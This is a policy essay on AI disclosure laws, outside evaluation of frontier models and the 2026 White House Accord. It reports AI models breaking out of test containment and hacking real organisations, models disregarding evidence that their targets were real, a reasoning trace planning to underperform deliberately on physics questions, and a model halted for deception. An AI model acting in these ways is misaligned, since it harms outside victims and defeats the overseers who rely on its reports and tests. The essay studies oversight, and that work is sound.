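Ahmed and Wahed found that large technology companies published more papers after 2012. The evidence that they have published less recently is weaker. The blog Roughly Daily quotes a July 2026 article in *Science* about a preprint from the team of John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how research is done. According to the article, more than half of AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth over $1 billion, had never led a research paper, and together they accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025.

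This shows that the start-ups publish little, but not that they publish less than before. Many unicorns build products on other companies' models and may have no research to report. The count also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have long published a lot of research.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research of five leading companies and six American universities. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and making them behave as intended, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. University researchers could in principle study these problems, but only the companies have full records of how people use their products.

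### What disclosure laws require

California, New York and the European Union have laws on what frontier developers must disclose. All three set their thresholds partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California and New York chose 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a month.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
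| Start | 1 January 2026 | Due 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the fullest duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| For the public | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with measures described "in detail" | Summary of training content |
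| For officials only | Serious incidents, and risks from internal use | Serious incidents, and disclosure statements | Technical documentation, risk reports and serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

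#### California

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the framework must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents, and that the company must update it at least once a year. Smaller developers that cross the compute threshold need no framework but must publish a basic report on each new model. Large developers' reports must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

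Companies write the frameworks themselves and may redact trade secrets or details whose publication would endanger security, as long as they explain the redactions where possible. The public can therefore see what a company has promised but has few ways to check whether the company kept its promises.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives more information. A large developer must send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary that omits names and anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to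 Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators made late changes that kept assessments of internal use confidential, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes, so a fine would hurt a company's reputation far more than its finances.

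#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The agreed changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and reduced penalties that could have reached $30 million.

New York still requires somewhat more than California. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail" in their frameworks, while California requires them to describe their approach. They must also explain how they govern their internal use of frontier models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports and, from 2028, publish annual reports on AI safety. A levy on large developers will fund the office, a smaller version of the arrangement that funds American bank supervisors.

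#### The European Union

European law gives officials more information than American state laws do, but it gives the public less. Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the EU AI Office. This rule also covers general-purpose models well below the frontier. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and have technical documentation ready for the office, including the model's size and the compute used to train it. A developer whose model may pose systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before August 2025.

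Companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice send the office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish a summary only where that would help assess or reduce the risk. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. The code was only a few months old, though, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

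#### The federal challenge to state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The department set up a task force for this in January 2026. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous could also lose some broadband funding.

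An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Lawyers have suggested it could argue that compulsory reports violate companies' freedom of speech, or that differing state rules burden trade between states. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that California's law already lets companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services accepts it as equally strict.

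### The testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The cases are useful for comparing how companies disclose incidents, because the four faced similar embarrassment but made different choices.

| Company | When it learned | When the public learned of its role | Delay | Who told the public first |
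|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 July | 21 July | 2 days | Hugging Face, which reported the breach on 16 July without knowing the source |
| Anthropic, three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | August | September | Up to about six weeks | Anthropic |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | About a week | The Information, a news site |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | About seven weeks | The Wall Street Journal |

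OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it knew its models were responsible, but the victim, Hugging Face, had already gone public. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had also contacted the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, after disclosing a separate breach on 4 August (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

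OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest of these breaches dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The search missed a fourth breach, from January, which was discovered in August.

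The same outside firm, Irregular, provided the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and it told the affected developers about the problem in late July. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta acknowledged its incident the day The Information reported it and promised a full account later. Google's breaches took place in May. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal's report, though it said it had informed authorities and made sure the three organisations knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

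Google's argument is weak because its model stopped in each case only after entering somebody else's systems. By September, three of its competitors had judged similar incidents important enough to acknowledge, although Meta did so under pressure from the press.

#### Whether any law compelled disclosure

None of the three AI laws required the companies to tell the public. New York's was not yet in force, and California's was in force but covers only four narrow kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of these, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. A third counts only if a catastrophic risk causes harm, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the breaches came close to meeting these conditions.

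The remaining kind requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's incident is the closest fit, because its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the models deceived OpenAI. Even if they did, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public could not obtain the report.

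In Europe, signatories of the code's safety chapter commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. These reports also go to officials. It is debatable whether the commitment covers breaches during a company's own testing. The AI Office could not yet impose fines when most of the breaches took place.

Ordinary data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that held the data to notify people, so they would have done little for the organisations that had not noticed an intruder. The deadlines in the AI laws have a related weakness. California's 15 days, for example, start when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic's January breach went undiscovered for about seven months. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but a duty to monitor tests and search old records might have.

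#### The price of speed

Disclosures made soon after an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. In September, after a fuller analysis, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that its models had disregarded evidence that they were attacking real systems and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

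The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, and it has since agreed to an outside investigation. But for about six weeks the public had only the company's more comforting account, which the company had the most to gain from. The UK institute, a public body, made a similar disclosure about itself when it reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August.

### Reasons for keeping information private

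Companies usually cite trade secrets, security and the danger of misuse as reasons for withholding information. California's law allows redactions for similar reasons, to protect trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

Trade secrecy best justifies withholding training methods, model design and the exact mix of data, which a competitor could copy. It also justifies withholding how a company divides compute between projects, since this could reveal its plans. It is a weaker reason for withholding a general description of where data came from. Companies have another motive for keeping that private, because authors and publishers may sue. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and a detailed list of sources would make further lawsuits easier to bring.

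Companies have good security reasons to withhold details of how they protect their model weights, flaws they have not yet fixed, and the names of organisations their models have harmed. Anthropic cited security when it withheld most records of its July incidents, though it released a lightly edited record of one. This reason usually no longer applies once the victims have repaired their systems.

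The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold step-by-step results from tests of biological or cyber abilities, and methods for getting around safeguards. A company can often publish the conclusion of such a test without the steps. None of the three reasons for secrecy justifies hiding whether test questions appeared in the training data, how often a company enforces its usage rules, or that an incident occurred.

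All three are also much stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure to a regulator. An agency that keeps secrets can receive a dangerous test result without helping a terrorist or a competitor. But its staff must be able to understand the result, and without publication nobody else can catch what they miss.

### Whether AI companies already disclose more than other industries

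Some accusations of secrecy against AI companies are unfair. The companies publish long reports on the dangers of their own products, often before anyone has been harmed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse, among other purposes, and it followed three such reports in 2025. Few manufacturers publish regular case studies of how criminals use their products. Even the incidents of 2026 partly support the companies' case, since outsiders would probably not have discovered Anthropic's breaches if it had not disclosed them.

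OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for problems and report them, which shows that competition does not always keep companies silent. These disclosures are also good evidence against the claim that AI companies publish little about risk.

In medicine and car manufacturing, much of what the public knows comes from a regulator that decides what companies must submit and can test it. A drug company cannot leave an unfavourable trial out of its application. AI companies choose most of what they report about their models and can stop reporting it when it becomes inconvenient, as several did between the 2024 and 2025 indexes. Stanford HAI observes that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

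California bans frontier AI companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To prove a violation, the attorney general would need to show what the company knew about its model when it made the statement, and the company holds most of that evidence.

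## What outsiders need in order to check a frontier system

Outsiders usually have to test a model to find out whether the company's account of it is true. The last premise of the argument from the resource gap is that they cannot do this without people, compute and access comparable to the company's. In one recent British evaluation, the successful runs used only about $7,000 worth of computing, but the evaluators also needed five months of specialist work and OpenAI's permission to use a model it had not yet released.

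### One evaluation, step by step

#### Choosing the question

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute (AISI) published the results of a test named Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test as measuring whether a model can, without human help, find a way through a company network that specialists have designed to be secure. The institute's earlier simulated networks contained weaknesses that their designers had planted, so a model always had something to find, whereas a real attacker has no such guarantee.

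Outsiders can choose a question without computing power or anyone's permission, but they need people who know how attackers work and roughly what current models can do. Otherwise they may write a test that every model passes or every model fails, which can't be used to distinguish between models.

#### Getting access

The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This version lacked the safeguards that normally stop customers from using the model for hacking. OpenAI released the model publicly in mid-November.

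At this step the evaluators depend almost entirely on the company. Four days is also too short to design a test, so it has to be ready before the model arrives. Twelve runs at the median length of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another, so the institute presumably ran several at once. That requires enough servers and a company willing to allow heavy use of the model just before a launch.

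#### Building the tasks

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's separate corporate, management and research systems, its signed or encrypted internal traffic and a special workstation for administrators. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. To succeed, it must obtain a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

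Even this team misconfigured a router, which let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking in from outside. The institute plans to fix this and to test models starting outside the network separately from models starting inside it. Building such a test takes little computing power and no help from the AI company, but it requires security skills that the institute had to find partly outside its own staff.

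Evaluators also have to stop the model from acting outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber test. Some agents had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and safer test designs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which is safer but less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up online.

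#### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on its instructions, its software tools and how many tokens, or fragments of text, it can read and write. Evaluators call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". For its shorter cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what frontier models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so that limit would have stopped it after about 3% of them.

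GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs it finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and costing a median of $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

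At those medians, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 at public prices. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) estimates that a technical employee costs a public body about $350,000 a year with all expenses, so one evaluator working for five months costs about $146,000. Evaluators also pay for trial runs and failures, but even ten times as much computing would have cost less than half of that $146,000.

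Good elicitation takes repeated experiments with different set-ups, and the people who trained the model probably know best which ones suit it. The institute describes its result as a minimum. A larger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it could each improve performance.

#### Reading the records

Evaluators need to read an AI agent's log, the full record of what it read, wrote and did, to find errors that don't show in the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods would check only whether the final booking was right, he said, so the agent could pass even if it had made a huge mistake on the way, such as buying the wrong ticket first.

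Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, applied log analysis to a well-known test in which agents handle customers of a fictional airline. They had results for 13 models on 50 tasks, scored by how often each model succeeded in all five attempts at a task. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI models then read the logs and judged whether the grading was fair, and the researchers checked those judgements by hand.

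Half the tasks, 25 in all, were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing them raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers concentrated their search on tasks that agents had failed, but they found a specific fault in each task they removed.

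The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's rules when a customer kept pressing it, even though the two models scored about the same. A company choosing between them by score alone would have missed this difference.

Reading logs takes much the same expertise as building the test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. Runs as long as those on Zero Energy are much harder to review. Companies can help by letting evaluators see a model's written reasoning, where signs of intent often appear before any action. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, included a plan to answer physics questions wrongly because a high score might bring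 a penalty. From the final answers alone, the model would have seemed not to know the physics.

#### Reporting

The institute published its results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and listed many limitations. Zero Energy, the simulated network, had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most real networks and had no cloud services or real users. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards.

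The results therefore support only the claim that these models can take over a small, hardened network on their own if they start with some access to its internal systems. They don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point, but still thought that the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided.

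Reporting takes few resources, but evaluators have to judge which details would help an attacker. They also need permission to publish, which the US centre's staff have lacked since June.

### What each level of access allows

What evaluators can conclude depends on what the company lets them use. The table sets out five levels of access.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
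|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model as customers use it | How the product behaves, and whether a particular trick defeats its safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Early release | A near-final version before launch | Whether a problem exists while the company can still fix it | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| Version without safeguards | A model that does not refuse dangerous tasks | What the model is able to do | How well the public safeguards work |
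| Internal workings | The weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs | Signs that a model recognises a test or is hiding an ability | What the model will do in new situations |
| Company records | Training records, internal test logs and incident files | Whether the company's statements match its own evidence | Dangers that the company never looked for |

An outsider can have one kind of access without the others. For Zero Energy, the UK institute had an early version without safeguards, so it could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's ability but not how often OpenAI's public safeguards would stop a hacker. A customer testing the public version can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

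Company records matter most for checking what a company has said. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to give independent evaluators confidential access to logs of the developers' own tests, with private details removed. Outsiders could then look for faulty tasks, cheating or dangerous steps in tests the company has already paid for. This would save them much of the computing and let them examine tests of models that the company uses only internally.

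### The voluntary testing agreements

The US centre and the UK institute obtain early versions through voluntary agreements. The centre signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

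According to NIST, these agreements let the centre test models before and after release, do research with the developers and work in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about a finding.

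Companies have good reasons to cooperate. They get skilled testing at little cost, and governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot legally find out for itself. But either the company or, in practice, its government can end the arrangement.

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

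Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior American official's explanation that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before allies received the models. That is a reasonable concern about a model that can find unknown flaws in software. But delaying access until the public release defeats the main purpose of early testing, which is to find problems before customers have the model.

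The institute kept some of its access. Its head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, though Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. By November it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Narayan was still cautious about how long this access would last, because Britain relies on "someone else's technology".

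The institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart, but it still lost access. Its reputation may have helped it regain access, since companies have more reason to share a model with people who are likely to find problems in it.

### What a public evaluator would cost

In 2026 IFP estimated the budget the US centre would need for its work under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could set basic standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models, looking for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities and for backdoors. An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million. It could test more often and thoroughly, work closely with the intelligence agencies and help shape international standards.

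The estimate starts from a salary of $195,200, which pensions, buildings and other costs raise to about $350,000 per employee. IFP adds 10% for further overhead, bringing the total to $385,000. It then adds 10% of that sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing, for a final cost of about $454,000 per employee. Dividing the centre's possible budgets by this figure gives the following staff numbers.

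| Annual budget | Employees | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the centre's present appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $26 million, "limited" | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million, "equipped" | 185 | $5.7 million |

IFP applies the same rate to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Pay makes a large difference to the result. At Anthropic's recorded average of about $107,000 a month per employee, with the same percentages added, $84 million would support only about 50 people.

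The equipped centre's computing budget is less than Anthropic spent on computing every three hours, on average, in the first half of 2026. It would pay for about 34,000 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, but a centre that wanted to run each of 100 equally long tests 20 times on 20 models a year would need 40,000 runs. Eight per cent for computing may therefore be too little if tests keep getting longer, although doubling it would add only $5.7 million to the annual cost.

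A more doubtful assumption is that tests can run for many years without major changes, freeing engineers for other work. The UK institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test network, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. The network can still measure weaker models, but it can no longer show how much stronger the next model is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that pace, a centre would need to keep most of its test builders.

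IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, so it has a reason to make the case look strong. But it describes its staffing estimates as conservative, and it consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared the estimates with staffing at similar bodies. Even if the true cost were twice as high, it would be a small fraction of what companies spend building the models.

### Whether checkers must match builders

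People who think small teams can check frontier models point out that a checker starts with the finished product. The builder has to find a training method that works, usually after many failed experiments, and then pay for it. Zero Energy's successful runs cost a few thousand dollars, while Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in half a year. The airline study also needed no data centre. A group of 11 researchers from universities, non-profit groups, companies and the UK institute found faults that had distorted the scores of models from several of the largest developers.

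AI tools make small teams more productive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to carry out a long task may be good at reading the record of one, because looking for a particular behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Reading existing logs also costs less than running more tests. But the AI judges that read the logs were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the study included newer models from both companies. A judge may share the blind spots of a model that the same company trained, which is a good reason to keep checking its work by hand. Frontier companies also have these tools, often in newer versions, so outsiders can do more with them but won't necessarily catch up.

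Outsiders can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. They can remove the safeguards, examine the internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. These models are also getting closer to the frontier. On 70 cyber tasks, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

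The open-weight models lagged further behind on a simulated network that required a long chain of attacks. The AI Security Institute, which ran these tests, warns that they do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Outsiders can learn a lot about how such models work, but a dangerous ability may first appear in a closed model that they cannot examine. They could study that ability once an open-weight model had it, but by then anyone who wanted to misuse it would have it too.

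*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies build the largest models because they can afford far more computing than universities. It adds that companies also share less of their work, so outsiders have less to test and the most influential models get less independent criticism.

Companies' dominance of AI supercomputers and frontier models is consistent with the first step, and there is good evidence for the second. Among 94 papers that introduced new models at a leading AI conference, teams with only company researchers were about 32 percentage points less likely to publish their code than teams with only academics.

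The last step is an inference, because Besiroglu and colleagues did not measure how much criticism models received. Some of their data suggest that academics will study a company's model when they can get it. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. The number of papers on BERT and related models at the same conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, although universities still had less computing power than Google.

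Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public computing for research on safety and on how models work, independent audits, and "structured access", which lets approved researchers use a model under controlled conditions while the company keeps the weights. The last two depend on access to a company's models, but would not require outsiders to match its computing.

Later evidence supports the concern about access more strongly than the concern about compute. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, which has the people and equipment to test it. Compute still matters, because an evaluator with too few tokens will underestimate a model's abilities and may wrongly call it safe. Public bodies can solve this for a few million dollars a year, but university researchers often have far less and may be unable to afford even repeated long runs.

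Skill is harder to buy than computing power. An evaluator who has never trained a frontier model can still design a test of its hacking ability and read the logs, and a security specialist may do both better than the model's builder. Experience building models is more useful for getting the best performance from a model, or for recognising that a strange result comes from how the company trained it. A public body probably needs some people with that experience, though far fewer than a company needs to train a model.

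Claims about training are the hardest for outsiders to check. Suppose a company says that its model is safer because it removed certain biology papers from the training data. To test this directly, outsiders would have to train the model twice, once with the papers and once without, and only a builder of frontier models could afford that. They could run the test on much smaller models, but the result might not hold for a large one. A more affordable option is to read the company's records of what it removed and what changed afterwards. Sharing those records would take very little computing, but the company would have to trust the readers with information that its competitors want.

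## Whether checks run or paid for by the companies can be independent

The employees who trained a model know more than anyone else about how they did it. A government that is short of such people can let the companies check their own models or have the companies pay someone else to do it. The American government largely took this approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety.

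### The case for self-policing

A company's engineers can watch a model throughout its training, read every record and change the model the same day, but the UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before the model's release. People who lack the engineers' knowledge may also write bad rules, such as requiring a test so easy that every new model passes it, and a legislature can take years to correct them. Even specialists misjudge how fast models improve, as the UK institute did when it designed Zero Energy.

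David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, praised the companies for accepting responsibility and adding outside audits. He thought this far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, doubts that voluntary promises are enough but agrees with Sacks about the wait.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A bank that fears an AI agent will damage its systems can buy from a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord was meant to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "safety is how trust is earned."

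The best recent evidence for this view is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to stop work on a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of deception. Sanger reports no outside order behind the decision, and abandoning a nearly finished model is expensive. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had staff who could see the danger in both cases, but managers acted on what they heard only in the first. More expertise would not have changed how managers responded.

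Commercial pressure is also weakest where the victims are not customers. Hugging Face did not choose to let OpenAI's models into its systems, and most victims of an engineered disease would never have bought anything from the company whose model helped create it. Customers also can't easily tell which developer tests most carefully, so a company that delays a launch for safety may lose sales to a faster rival and gain little reputation for caution.

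### The White House Accord

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump himself. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

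1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
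4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies guard against false accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. In accounting, though, the law requires listed companies to have an outside audit, the auditors follow common standards, a public body inspects their work, and investors can read their opinion.

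The accord has no equivalent of these supports. Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and nobody has to publish them.

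Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams, with the power to blow the whistle. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay, but the accord mentions only an auditor or evaluator who makes assessments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it and promised to name an overseer within days (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

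Nine weeks after the signing, the main public result was a timetable, set on 3 December when members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force met all six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

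AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary written before that meeting, argues that every signatory already had all four layers and gave up nothing by signing. The December deadlines are some evidence against this, since a company that already had an internal team and an auditor would not need a deadline to get them. Some of the six may have had much less in place than others.

The same commentary also suggests that the companies may be writing their own future regulation. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time". If Congress copied them, the six companies would already comply, while smaller developers would have to build audit teams and board committees from scratch. That is a fair worry about a law that applied to everyone, but lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California's disclosure law does from its most extensive duties. Amodei and Zuckerberg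 both called the accord "a start", so even its signatories do not present it as complete.

### Who controls the examiner

Someone has to choose an examiner, pay for the work, grant access and decide whether to keep the examiner, and someone may also be able to block publication. The company may hold only some of these powers, so "independent" in the accord could describe very different arrangements.

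The table compares an auditor under the accord with the US centre and METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

| | Auditor under the accord | METR | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner | The company | The company and METR, by agreement | The government |
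| Who pays | Not specified, but normally the company | Donors and public bodies, while companies supply free use of models | Congress |
| Who grants access | The company | The company | The company |
| Who can end the work | The company | The company or METR | The administration, which removed a director in April 2026 |
| Who can block publication | The company, unless its contract provides otherwise | The company, for its confidential evidence | The administration, which halted reports in June 2026 |

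The companies control access in all three cases, whoever pays. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that an examiner can speak freely, because the US government silenced its own centre.

#### A private evaluator that takes no company money

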